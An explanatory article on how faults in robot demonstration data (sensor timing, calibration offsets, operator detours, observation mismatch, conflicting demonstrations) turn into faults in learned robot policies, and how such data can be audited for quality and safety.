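# Data quality and training data audits for learned robot policies

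## Learned robot policies and the data they are trained on

A learned robot policy is a trained model that turns a robot's sensor readings, and often a written instruction, into movements. Whereas a conventional industrial robot repeats a path that an engineer programmed, a learned policy gets its behaviour from recorded examples, most of which people make by steering the robot through the task. Learned policies can now fold cardboard boxes and pull credit cards out of wallets. Because a policy learns from these recordings, a fault in them can become a fault in how the robot moves. A data audit is a documented check of such a dataset against stated requirements, with findings that other people can verify.

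### From the operator's hand to the policy

To teach a two-armed robot to load plates into a dish rack, an operator can steer it through a control device, a method called teleoperation, while a computer records the process. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, used a second arm identical to the robot's as the control device. The operator moves this "leader" arm, and the robot's arm follows. One recorded execution of the task is called a demonstration, or episode.

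Each recording in XDOF's *ABC-130k*, a large open dataset of two-armed manipulation, includes six joint angles per arm, the position and orientation of each gripper, and how far each gripper is open, on a scale from 0 to 1. Robot engineers call these readings of the robot's own state proprioception. The recording also includes the actions, video from one camera above the table and one on each wrist, the cameras' calibration, and the name of the task. NeoteAI's *OpenNeoData*, another open dataset, specifies that for its robot arms the "state" is the measured joint position and the "action" is the commanded one. This distinction matters to an auditor because the two differ whenever the arm lags behind the command or presses against something.

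These streams are not synchronized. The sensors in ABC-130k run on independent clocks, so video frame 200 may not match joint reading 200, and XDOF tells users to pair each frame with the joint reading nearest in time. Each time step in the training set is therefore reconstructed from separate recordings, and the pairing can be wrong.

Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained policies on this kind of data in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*. The model receives three small images and 14 numbers for the state of the joints and grippers. It outputs the next 30 target positions, which cover one second of movement at 30 steps per second. Training adjusts the model so that, given a recorded moment, its output is closer to what the operator did next.

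That procedure is behaviour cloning. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, write its loss, the number that training tries to make small, as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded pairs, $s$ is the robot's state, $a$ is the demonstrator's action in that state, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that action. If the policy chooses among a fixed list of actions, a recorded action with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore pushes the policy most strongly towards the recorded actions it rates least likely, and a corrupted action will often be one of those.

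The formula has no term for whether the plate ended up in the rack, so a fumble counts as much as a clean grasp. The sum also covers only states that demonstrators visited, so the policy has no target once its own small errors have compounded and taken it to other states. The models of Allshire and colleagues use a newer loss that trains the network to turn random noise into the recorded sequence of actions, but the recorded action is still the target.

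A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes images and a language instruction and outputs robot actions. It is usually built on a network already trained on images and text. Allshire and colleagues built a VLA on Gemma 3, a four-billion-parameter vision-language model, and compared it with a policy that uses lighter vision and language encoders. They trained both on the same 7,000 hours of internal data. The best version of each fully completed about 33 per cent of trials, averaged over three tasks, but the VLA did better than the other policy at the largest training batch size. Both designs take the instruction as an input, so a wrong instruction corrupts the training of either.

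### Where the data come from

Teleoperation is only one source of training data. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) arranges the sources by a trade-off in which recordings cost more per hour the more closely they match what a robot will execute.

Teleoperated data are among the more expensive to collect, since every hour needs a robot, an operator and someone to reset the scene. Their main advantage is that the robot has actually made the recorded movements. Their faults come mostly from awkward controls. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, points out that operators often cannot feel what the robot touches, which makes delicate work hard to demonstrate, and that, as he understands it, only a fraction of the recordings ends up useful. Virtual-reality controllers can add delay and lose precision. In some set-ups the operator guides the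 robot's arm by a handle, so the training images show a human hand that will be absent when the robot works alone. Some systems also help the operator by guessing the intended grasp. Ye and colleagues want dataset makers to report the amount of help, because it affects the recorded trajectory.

Handheld grippers allow people to collect data without a robot. A person carries a gripper fitted with a camera through a kitchen or workshop, and software reconstructs the gripper's path. This is cheaper than collecting data with a robot and can be done in more places. But the devices in OpenNeoData have no joint encoders, so the dataset has only the gripper's tracked path, and tracking degrades when something blocks the camera or the hand moves fast. Nobody knows whether a robot could follow the path until one tries. For *FastUMI‑100K* (2025), a handheld dataset of 600 hours, collection teams monitored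 data quality live.

First-person human video is another source of training data. The newsletter Understanding AI described a startup that offered to clean New York apartments for free so that it could film the cleaners' work with cameras under their cap brims. Such video is plentiful and shows real physics, but the actions have to be estimated. Software must infer the hand's pose, often while the hand hides the point of contact, and then translate it to a machine with different fingers. The translated motion can look right even when the robot cannot carry it out with the same contact.

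Simulation provides exact labels at almost no cost per episode, but its most common fault is inaccurate physics. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot learned to hammer a nail by trial and error. With fine-grained rewards, the robot took 50 hours of training and learned an awkward grip that would probably fail in reality, partly because the simulator modelled friction imperfectly. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned better technique in about six hours. Scripted simulation also shows only the strategies its programmers thought of.

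Finally, a robot can record its own runs, or rollouts. These contain the failures and recoveries that skilled demonstrators rarely show, but they also reflect the limits of the policy that produced them, and a weak policy produces many poor trajectories. ArmnetBench, a release described by Ye and colleagues, holds 3,118 rollouts with outcome labels, of which 2,288 are failures. Such data is useful if the labels are right, but training on all of it as though it were expert work is harmful. A common compromise is to have a person take over when the robot gets into trouble and to record the correction. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) starts from 32,518 teleoperated household trajectories, or 531.7 hours. According to Ye and colleagues' summary of its clothes-folding experiments, additional expert demonstrations helped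 less and less, while corrections at the points where the policy failed continued to help.

### How much there is

The table gives dataset sizes as the publishers state them. It includes two datasets not mentioned earlier. People recorded genrobot.ai's *10Kh-RealOmin-OpenData* in homes with handheld grippers, and *Open X-Embodiment* combines 60 older datasets from 34 laboratories.

| Dataset | Contents | Stated size |
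|---|---|---|
| XDOF's ABC-130k | Teleoperated two-armed robot | 130,703 episodes, 3,590.7 hours |
| NeoteAI's OpenNeoData | Five robot platforms and two handheld device families | Over 200,000 trajectories, over 5,000 hours |
| *10Kh-RealOmin-OpenData* | Two-handed handheld grippers | Over 5 million clips, over 13,000 hours |
| *FastUMI‑100K* | Handheld grippers | 600 hours |
| *Open X-Embodiment* | 22 types of robot | Over 1 million trajectories |

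Robot datasets are small compared with the text available to language models. Potter cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's stock of good, accessible text is about 300 trillion tokens, all of which already existed for language models to use. *RoboAtom* (2026) pooled 16 robot datasets and got about 9,375 hours on real robots and 7,508 in simulation. The real-robot hours equal a little more than a year of one robot running continuously. Human video is far more plentiful. The survey by Ye and colleagues lists one collection of 967,000 hours.

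The reported dataset sizes are also unreliable, so an auditor who needs to know a dataset's size has to count the files. Allshire and colleagues give ABC-130k as 134,806 episodes and 3,553 hours, which is more episodes and fewer hours than the dataset's own page states. For DROID, a widely used single-arm dataset, Ye and colleagues list 76,000 trajectories and 350 hours, the *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) lists 92,000 trajectories, and the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) lists about 95,000 trajectories and 500 hours. Different releases or filters might explain these gaps. The figures on the RealOmin page are harder to reconcile with each other. The page gives a median clip length of 210 seconds, but if half of its five million clips lasted at least that long, those clips alone would total more than 145,000 hours. Either the page uses "clip" in two different senses or one of the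 figures is wrong.

### Auditing, curating and testing

Ye and colleagues also audited 10,207 hours of robot trajectories, some of them simulated, from six dataset families. Their software checked for sudden jumps in motion, gripper positions that don't match the joint angles, extreme values, and arms that move against their commands. Together with basic validity checks, this flagged 135 hours, or 1.32 per cent. The flagged share was 2.8 per cent in one family, InternData-A1, and under 0.1 per cent in another, RoboMIND. Most of the flagged time came from comparing gripper positions with joint angles, and those mismatches may reflect errors in the software's model of the robot rather than in the recordings.

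Ye and colleagues audited the data, flagging suspect frames but removing none. Curation means acting on such findings by removing, relabelling, reweighting or adding episodes before training. SiMDex, one curation method in the survey, selected about 1.5 million relevant samples out of 32 million from first-person video. Its developers report that the robot's success rate rose to 61.1 per cent, compared with 47.7 per cent for a random sample of the same size. That comparison required a third activity, testing the trained policy on its task. Ye and colleagues ran no such test on their flagged data, and they state that their exclusion rate is not evidence of better policies.

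Testing cannot replace an audit either, because it shows that a policy fails without showing which recordings caused the failure. It also gives only an imprecise estimate of how often the policy fails. Allshire and colleagues ran 50 trials per task in their comparison of designs, which is a large number for physical experiments. Even if all 50 had succeeded, the result would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of nearly 6 per cent.

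### What "quality" can mean

Belkhale and colleagues complain that researchers use "data quality" loosely, sometimes to mean the demonstrator's skill and sometimes the range of states in the data. An auditor needs to distinguish at least four meanings, and the plate episode can illustrate all of them.

A recording is correct if its numbers match what physically happened. It is wrong if, for example, the wrist camera runs a fifth of a second late or a joint reports the wrong angle. Software can find many such faults without knowing what the task is. A label is correct if the attached text describes the episode. If the robot is handling a plate, the label "Put the cup in the rack" is wrong even when the recording is flawless, and a person or a model has to compare the text with the video to notice. Allshire and colleagues find both kinds of problem in Open X-Embodiment, where the language and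 the description of the action format are noisy enough to make the data hard to use.

Good execution means that the operator performed the task well. An episode may be accurately recorded and correctly labelled even though the plate reached the rack only after two collisions and a long hesitation. Judging execution therefore requires a standard for how the task should be done. Adequate coverage is a property of the whole dataset, which might contain a thousand excellent episodes with white plates and an empty rack but none with a glass in the way. To assess coverage, auditors must first describe where the robot will work.

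In *The Robot Data Factory*, Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between how well sensors captured an interaction and how informative the interaction was. They say a failed episode can be high-quality data if the record shows what went wrong and why. This is true for studying failures or training a model to detect them, but a policy trained on the episode with plain behaviour cloning would imitate the failure.

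Because the quality of a dataset depends on how it is used, Belkhale and colleagues define it by how closely the states visited by a policy trained on the data, with a given algorithm, match those visited by the demonstrator. This definition is precise, but applying it requires a trained policy, so an audit of the raw data alone must use substitute measures. Each substitute needs its own evidence that it predicts the robot's behavior.

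### Why robot data are harder to judge than text or images

The quality of a robot demonstration depends on its trajectory, so a check that looks at frames one by one will miss part of it. A reviewer can spot a cat photo mislabeled "dog" from the image and label alone, but needs the surrounding seconds to judge a frame of a motionless robot arm. The arm may be waiting for a door to finish opening, or the operator may have lost concentration. Belkhale and colleagues list such pauses among the things that make demonstrations hard to learn from.

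Because the datasets are small, each fault matters more. RoboDojo collected 100 demonstrations per task from four operators, partly to dilute personal habits. If the four contributed equally, one operator's odd way of gripping would still appear in a quarter of each task's demonstrations.

An episode can succeed and still contain poor handling. Ye and colleagues warn that a success rate can hide cases where the robot let the object slip or squeezed it too hard, and cite a benchmark, SoftVTBench, that uses touch sensing to measure both in runs counted as successful. Training data can have the same problem. If an operator slightly crushes the packaging in each demonstration but still delivers the package, a filter that keeps successful episodes will keep them all, and a policy trained on them by behaviour cloning will learn to squeeze too hard.

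### Reliability and safety

A robot is reliable if it completes its task at a known rate under stated conditions, and safe if it doesn't hurt anyone. A trial can count as a failure because the robot safely stopped when a person reached across the table, or as a success even though the robot swept past the person's fingers to finish on time.

Most research on robot data measures only reliability. Allshire and colleagues compare designs and report the share of tasks completed, the average progress and the computing delay. Belkhale and colleagues begin by warning that noise or bias in the data could lead a robot to injure someone, but their experiments track the success rate. In their survey, Ye and colleagues mention two exceptions. HARP-Bench is a simulation benchmark for manipulation around active people, and DiscoDemo is a method that filters simulated demonstrations for task-specific safety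 as well as success. They note that DiscoDemo does not guarantee physical safety.

An auditor should therefore be cautious about treating an improvement in task success as evidence of improved safety. If a data check raises success from 70 to 80 per cent, rare dangerous contacts may have become more frequent, less frequent or neither, and a few dozen trials with no person nearby are not enough to determine which. The training data provide little evidence either, because operators have good reason to keep hazardous moments out of their demonstrations.

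## How errors in the data become errors in behaviour

A robot's actions determine its next camera images and joint sensor readings. If a policy moves a plate a few millimetres too far to the left, the next image differs slightly from every image in the training data. The next action is likely to be a little worse, and after a second or two the plate may hit the side of the rack. Researchers call this compounding error, and it is the main reason a small fault in the recordings can cause a large error in the robot's movement.

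### How small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a limit on the damage. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected cost of a run of $T$ steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. The learned policy is $\pi$ and the demonstrator's is $\pi^*$. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the learned policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, measured in the states the demonstrator visited. The bound contains the square of $T$ because the policy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can raise the cost of up to $T$ steps.

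If a task has 100 steps and the policy errs on one step in a thousand ($\varepsilon$ = 0.001), the bound on the extra cost is 100² × 0.001 = 10, a tenth of the maximum possible cost. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected extra cost would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Faults in the data affect the bound through $\varepsilon$, so if corrupted recordings raised the error rate to 0.002, the bound would double to 20.

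This is a worst case, but some problems come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the predictor uses its own earlier outputs as inputs. With the numbers above, his formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes. The damage is smaller if the demonstrator could recover from a wrong action within a few steps. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. If $u$ is 5, the limit in the example is 0.5. Here, however, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the learned policy itself reaches, and ordinary demonstrations don't reveal it. This is one reason to record people's corrections while a policy runs.

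*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss given in the previous section. It showed that with a deterministic demonstrator and a single network for all time steps, the bound on the reward lost relative to the demonstrator grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. If the total reward for a run stays within a fixed range regardless of its length, the bound doesn't grow with length at all. In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using demonstrators trained by reinforcement learning, performance did not worsen as the tasks got longer.

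Their main results assume that some setting of the network reproduces the demonstrator exactly. A human operator can violate that assumption by looking at something the robot's cameras don't show. The analysis also requires the policy to match the demonstrator's choices very closely in probability, which is reasonable for words or game buttons but not for joint angles. A policy that outputs 41.3 degrees where the operator commanded 41.2 has picked a different action, so under this requirement nearly every action counts as a mistake. The effect on the robot's behaviour depends on how large the error is and whether later movements shrink or magnify it.

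Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a policy's errors in operation can exceed its errors on the demonstrator's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. They showed this for any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from demonstrations, using control problems that look easy because the demonstrator is also smooth and deterministic and disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two systems that produce indistinguishable demonstrations but need different responses to a disturbance, so whatever the policy learns will destabilize one of them. In their simulation of such a system, policies that sent no commands eventually did better than every learned policy, because the errors of the policies without commands stopped growing.

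Stability strongly affects how far small errors grow. If every step magnifies a deviation by 5 per cent, an error of one millimetre grows to about 13 centimetres in 100 steps. If every step instead shrinks past deviations by 5 per cent, the total deviation stays within two centimetres, even when the policy adds a new one-millimetre error at each step.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. Their simulations also suggest that more complex policies help, including those that output a "chunk" of several actions and execute it before taking a new observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that long enough chunks prevent exponential growth when the system is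 stable without the policy's help. Many robot arms roughly meet this condition, because a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards whatever position the policy commands.

When the system is not stable by itself, the data have to change, because changing the policy isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues propose adding random noise to the demonstrator's movements during collection, so that the recordings show how to return from small deviations. On a simulated running robot, this worked about as well as methods that repeatedly query the expert. A filter that keeps only the smoothest episodes could therefore discard the recordings that prevent errors from growing.

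### Action divergence and transition diversity

Variation in a dataset can help or harm, depending on its source. Belkhale and colleagues distinguish two sources. Action divergence is the difference between the learned policy's actions and the demonstrator's in the same state. Transition diversity is the variety of states that follow a given state, for example because a plate slips by a different amount each time.

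They connect action divergence to compounding error with the bound

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_{\pi_A},\rho_{\pi_E}) \le \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^t_{\pi_A}}\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_A(\cdot\mid s),\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. The left side compares the states visited by the learned policy $\pi_A$ with those visited by the demonstrator $\pi_E$. The right side multiplies the action divergence at each time step $t$ of an $H$-step task by the number of steps that remain. In a 100-step task, a mismatch on the first step counts a hundred times as much as the same mismatch on the last. An operator's hesitation while reaching for the plate may therefore matter more than one after letting go of it.

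Action divergence depends on the operator as well as the training method. If an operator pauses at random or grips the plate differently each time, the network has to learn a complicated distribution of actions from a few examples of each state. Belkhale and colleagues therefore recommend collecting consistent actions.

Transition diversity can help because it shows the policy more of the states it might drift into. It can also spread a small dataset too thin. Belkhale and colleagues describe this with a simplified model in which the policy is perfect in familiar states and random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ affects each of the state's $d$ dimensions. The chance that the next state lies within a distance $\delta$ of at least one of $N$ recorded next states is

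$$P = 1-\left(1-\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sigma}\right)^{d}\right)^{N}$$

where erf is the error function from statistics. With two dimensions, ten recordings and $\delta$ equal to $\sigma$, the chance is about 96 per cent. Doubling the noise lowers it to about 55 per cent, and collecting 50 recordings instead of ten brings it back up to 98 per cent.

Belkhale and colleagues wrote scripts that solved two simulated tasks, moving a point around an obstacle and fitting a square nut onto a peg. In some datasets they added noise to the physics, so the script's recorded actions were still correct for wherever the robot ended up. In others they added noise to the script's actions, so the recorded actions were wrong. They could match the two kinds of dataset to cover the same states. Physics noise generally improved the trained policies up to a point. On the nut task with 200 episodes,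 performance began to fall once the noise passed a standard deviation of 0.3. Policies trained with action noise did only moderately worse than those trained with physics noise when the datasets were large, but much worse when they were small, because a few noisy examples were not enough for the errors to average out. An auditor who measures only how many different states a dataset contains would give the matched datasets the same score.

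Consistency is harder to measure in human data. Belkhale and colleagues examined demonstrations of the nut task from robomimic, a collection of manipulation datasets that groups operators by skill. Each of the three multi-operator groups had 100 demonstrations. From the best group to the worst, the trained policies succeeded 36, 12 and 2 per cent of the time. The demonstrations were longer in the worse groups, averaging 190, 250 and 350 steps. But the measured variance of the actions was 0.062, 0.099 and 0.061, which makes the worst group look the most consistent. The researchers noticed that these operators were grasping different parts of the nut, and they suspect that a measure based on single time steps misses such differences in strategy.

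### When demonstrations conflict

A robot has to carry a plate past a jug. In half of the demonstrations the operator swings the plate 20 centimetres to the left, and in the other half 20 centimetres to the right. Both are good solutions. Suppose the policy outputs a single sideways movement $a$ and training minimizes its squared error. The average loss is

$$\tfrac12(a-20)^2+\tfrac12(a+20)^2 = a^2+400$$

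which is smallest when $a$ is zero. The policy carries the plate straight into the jug, although no operator ever did so. An uneven split doesn't necessarily help. If 80 per cent of operators go left, the best single prediction is 12 centimetres to the left, which still hits a jug whose near side extends 15 centimetres from the middle.

In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) call each separate group of valid actions a mode. They explain that training with squared error makes a policy average the modes, as does training with the logarithmic loss if the policy can only represent a single bell curve. For example, a robot can often reach the same gripper position with its elbow up or down, but averaging the two sets of joint angles may put the gripper somewhere else.

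Several policy designs can represent both ways round the jug, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) sorts them by method. Diffusion and flow policies start from random noise and turn it step by step into an action, so different noise can send the robot left or right. Latent-variable policies add a hidden variable that can represent the choice of strategy. Behavior Transformers sort the recorded actions into clusters, choose one cluster and then adjust the action within it. Energy-based policies assign every possible action a score and search for one that scores well. On an insertion task with a one-millimetre tolerance, an energy-based policy succeeded 83.3 per cent of the time, compared with 6.7 per cent for a policy trained on squared error. Chunking alone doesn't solve the problem, because a policy can average whole sequences of actions as well as single ones.

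Even the more expressive designs can lose a mode or produce actions between modes. Datres and colleagues show that if the network in a diffusion or flow policy is smooth, similar noise must lead to similar actions. Between the noise that leads left and the noise that leads right, the output must therefore either change very sharply or pass through the jug. Latent-variable policies are usually trained with a penalty that limits how much information the hidden variable carries about the action. Datres and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this information is at most $C/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty and $C$ is a constant. Reliably keeping an even choice between two modes takes $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so a large enough penalty makes it impossible.

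A policy can favour one behaviour even when its training data contain two in equal amounts. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) trained ten diffusion policies to turn a T-shaped object by pushing it either clockwise or anticlockwise. Every training batch contained both directions equally, but each policy pushed almost entirely one way. The preferred direction varied from policy to policy, so the object's shape did not explain it. Such a preference is harmless if the preferred direction is always available, but a nuisance if something blocks it. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), which presents a driving policy, found that a basic diffusion policy could represent both left and right turns but could behave inconsistently in complex city driving with no set route.

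It is also unclear how often conflicts matter. Datres and colleagues found few in standard simulation benchmarks, where plain regression performed competitively. An auditor should check whether a dataset contains conflicts before assuming they explain a policy's failures.

When demonstrations conflict, an auditor also needs to know whether both actions are correct, because an expressive policy may learn faults as readily as valid alternatives. If a fifth of the operators bump a jug, a policy that reproduces the data accurately will also bump it about a fifth of the time. A wrong instruction creates a similar conflict by pairing one command with two different tasks.

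### When the operator sees more than the robot

Sometimes demonstrations conflict only because the recording leaves out the reason for the operator's choice. An operator might close the gripper after seeing from the side that it has reached the plate's edge, while the robot's only camera has a blocked view from the front. In the data, the gripper then closes for no visible reason. This problem, which researchers call observation mismatch, can lead to causal confusion, in which a policy ties its action to something that merely accompanied the operator's decision. If the operator usually paused before closing the gripper, the policy might learn the shortcut of closing it after any pause.

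The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team tested such a mismatch and two other data faults in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026). The team fine-tuned π0.5, a VLA that Physical Intelligence published in 2025, on its own demonstrations and ran the resulting policies on real robots. EqualOcean's *China Embodied AI Data Platform Maniformer Raises Hundreds of Mns RMB* describes Maniformer as a data-services company that the robot maker AgiBot incubated and that began in February 2026. Maniformer sells robot data, so it stands to gain if customers conclude that careful collection matters. The evidence is also narrow, because the team used only one task for each fault, one model and one way of representing actions. Some experiments used artificial faults, and some relied on a single training run, so chance differences between runs could account for part of the effects.

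In the first test, the robot had to pick up a block that lay outside its initial view, using whichever hand was nearer. The team collected demonstrations in three ways and ran 30 trials with each resulting policy.

For the first set, the operator stood in the room, saw the block and reached for it at once. The policy trained on these demonstrations chose the correct arm 50 per cent of the time, the same as guessing. For the second set, the operator had only the robot's view but already knew where the block was, and again reached without looking for it. The policy chose correctly 53 per cent of the time. For the third set, the operator made the robot lean over until its camera showed the block, and then chose an arm. This policy chose correctly in all 30 trials.

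The first two policies failed because the robot's first image didn't show where the block was, while the recorded action depended on the block's position. More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because each new episode would show the same image followed by a reach to the left or right. The second condition also shows that restricting the operator to the robot's cameras isn't enough. The operator has to find the block's position through those cameras during the recording, and the training data must keep the images that show it.

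The gap of 47 percentage points in arm choice between the second and third policies is too large to be explained by chance (95 per cent confidence interval 27 to 64 points). The three policies completed the whole task in 33, 40 and 60 per cent of trials, so choosing the correct arm every time did not ensure success. The 30 correct choices out of 30 are also compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10 per cent.

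An operator may act on information that the robot's sensors have not recorded. File checks can easily miss this fault, because every camera can work, every joint reading can be accurate and every episode can succeed even when it is present. To find it, an auditor has to compare what the operator knew at each decision with what the sensors had recorded by then.

### When the joints report the wrong angle

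The second test concerned joint-zero offsets, calibration errors that make a joint report the wrong angle. For example, a joint at 30 degrees might always report 34. The effect on training depends on how the dataset represents actions.

If actions are absolute joint angles, two robots making the same movement produce different labels. One recording has a target of 35 degrees and the other has 39, even though both arms go to the same place. A policy that relies mainly on images is then trained to predict two different targets from nearly the same image. Regression would average them to 37 degrees, which is wrong for both robots. A diffusion policy could represent both targets, but it might choose the wrong one for the robot it is controlling.

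The team instead used delta actions, which record the change in each joint angle. Moving from 30 to 35 degrees and from 34 to 39 are both changes of five degrees, so a constant offset cancels out of the action. But the offset remains in the proprioception, so the same reported angle can correspond to different physical positions in different episodes.

The task was to take a test tube from one rack with the left arm, pass it to the right arm and insert it into another rack. The team trained policies on four mixtures of 100 episodes and added artificial offsets to the readings of all 14 joints. It then measured success in the precise part of the task on a correctly calibrated robot, with 30 trials per policy.

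| Training episodes | Success |
|---|---|
| 100 clean | 63.3% |
| 25 clean, 75 with offsets that do not cancel out | 66.7% |
| 100 with offsets that average to zero | 20.0% |
| 100 with offsets that do not cancel out | 26.7% |

The first two results differ by a single trial, so a mixture that was only a quarter clean appears to have been enough, although with so few trials a real drop of about 20 percentage points could have gone undetected. The evidence for a difference between the second and fourth rows is stronger. Those mixtures shared 75 episodes, and replacing the 25 clean ones reduced success by 40 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 15 to 59.

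Having the calibration offsets average to zero across episodes did not help. A policy uses one set of joint readings at a time, so an error of +4 degrees in one episode does not cancel an error of −4 degrees in another. Instead, the policy is trained on two different, incorrect relationships between the arm's reported angles and the images. An auditor who checks only a dataset's average calibration error would miss this.

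The team attributes the mixed dataset's success to two effects: inconsistent joint readings made the model rely more on its cameras, and it learned from the clean episodes how the test robot's readings relate to real positions. This is plausible, but the team did not test it directly. The result would also be convenient for a company with an archive of more than 207,000 collection hours, because it implies that old data with different calibrations can still be useful.

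In a further test, the team put the calibration error on the deployed robot instead of in the training data. All 30 trials failed, and a clean dataset would not have prevented this. With delta actions, the commanded changes can still be right, but at every step the policy acts on readings for a posture that the arm is not in. The team doesn't state how large the offset was, so an auditor can't use the result to decide how much error is tolerable. The result does justify checking the deployed robot's joint readings at a known pose before each deployment, and recording which calibration each training episode used.

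### Why policies smooth out some faults and copy others

The third test dealt with successful but inefficient demonstrations. The robot moved a block with its right arm and then repeated the operation with its left. The team trained four policies on 100 demonstrations each, of which 0, 20, 50 or 80 per cent contained pauses and detours. In the inefficient demonstrations, the wrists travelled 33 per cent further on average, and the joints had about 1.8 times as much jerk. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is high in shaky movement.

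| Measure | 0% detours | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path in the demonstrations (m) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Wrist path of the policy (m) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Jerk in the demonstrations (rad/s³) | 3.29 | 3.82 | 4.73 | 5.46 |
| Jerk of the policy (rad/s³) | 3.23 | 3.28 | 3.98 | 4.21 |
| Speed mismatch between action chunks | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Time to final release (s) | 25.3 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 32.6 |

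Between the cleanest and the most contaminated dataset, the average path in the demonstrations grew by 21.5 centimetres and the policy's path by 19.4, so the policy reproduced about 90 per cent of the extra distance. It reproduced only about 45 per cent of the extra jerk. It also took 29 per cent longer to finish. Its average speed while moving hardly changed, so the extra time came mainly from travelling further and waiting more.

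The most likely reason for the difference is that shaky movements vary more between demonstrations than detours do. Suppose ten operators each wobble by about a centimetre at unrelated moments. The wobbles largely cancel, leaving an average of about three millimetres. If all ten swing ten centimetres to the same side, the average is still ten centimetres. A detour also adds training examples in which the arm has started to swing out and the recorded action is to continue the swing. The team did not test this explanation. Generative policies also don't simply average their data, so the wobbles would cancel less completely than in this example.

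Pauses had a less direct effect. The four policies made 24.0, 23.3, 37.0 and 32.0 slowdowns per ten episodes, so the number did not rise steadily with the share of bad demonstrations. Changes in speed and direction increased more clearly. Direction reversals rose from 3.2 per metre with the cleanest dataset to 10.0 with the most contaminated, and the speeds of successive action chunks matched less well. The team suggests that pauses pair the same state with both "wait" and "move", so one chunk may end with one action and the next begin with the other.

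Some of these effects appeared when only 20 per cent of the demonstrations were bad. The policy's jerk was almost unchanged, but the mismatch between chunks had risen from 0.36 to 0.58, and the task took 13 per cent longer. An auditor who tests only for smooth movement could therefore approve a dataset that already slows the robot down. Removing every indirect movement would also be a mistake, because leaning over to find the block made the first test succeed. The auditor needs to know whether the demonstrator took a detour to gather information, to avoid something or only to compensate for poor controls.

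The same team measured how controls produce such movements. In a simulated reaching task with a two-centimetre target, an extra delay of 200 milliseconds increased the average completion time from about 13 to 26 seconds, as operators overshot, waited for the video and corrected themselves. In another experiment, operators picked an item off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot. When they operated every part of the robot with one pair of hand controllers, the median time was 35.7 seconds. It fell to 16.7 seconds when a headset controlled the base and head and software positioned the waist.

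The way an arm is controlled during recording can also add contact force that cameras do not show. In a representative recording of a door opening, the peak contact force was 120.5 newtons when the arm rigidly followed position commands and 34.6 newtons when it could yield to contact. The rigid arm opened the door in 25 of 30 attempts, so filtering the recordings by success would not detect the extra force. The researchers did not train policies on the two sets of recordings, so it is not known how much of the extra force a policy would learn to apply.

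## Deciding what the data must cover

A dataset can be free of recording faults and still contain no episode in which someone reaches across the robot's path. To notice the gap, an auditor needs a list of what the data should contain. In a safety audit, that list starts with hazards, the ways the robot could hurt someone. Legal requirements for representative data can add to the list, but the auditor still has to identify the hazards of a particular robot in a particular kitchen.

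### From a hazard to a data requirement

AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning, includes a procedure for listing what the data must cover. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the method into six stages. The first two turn hazards into safety requirements for the learned component, the third deals with data, and the last three deal with training, testing and installing the model. The documents from each stage go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

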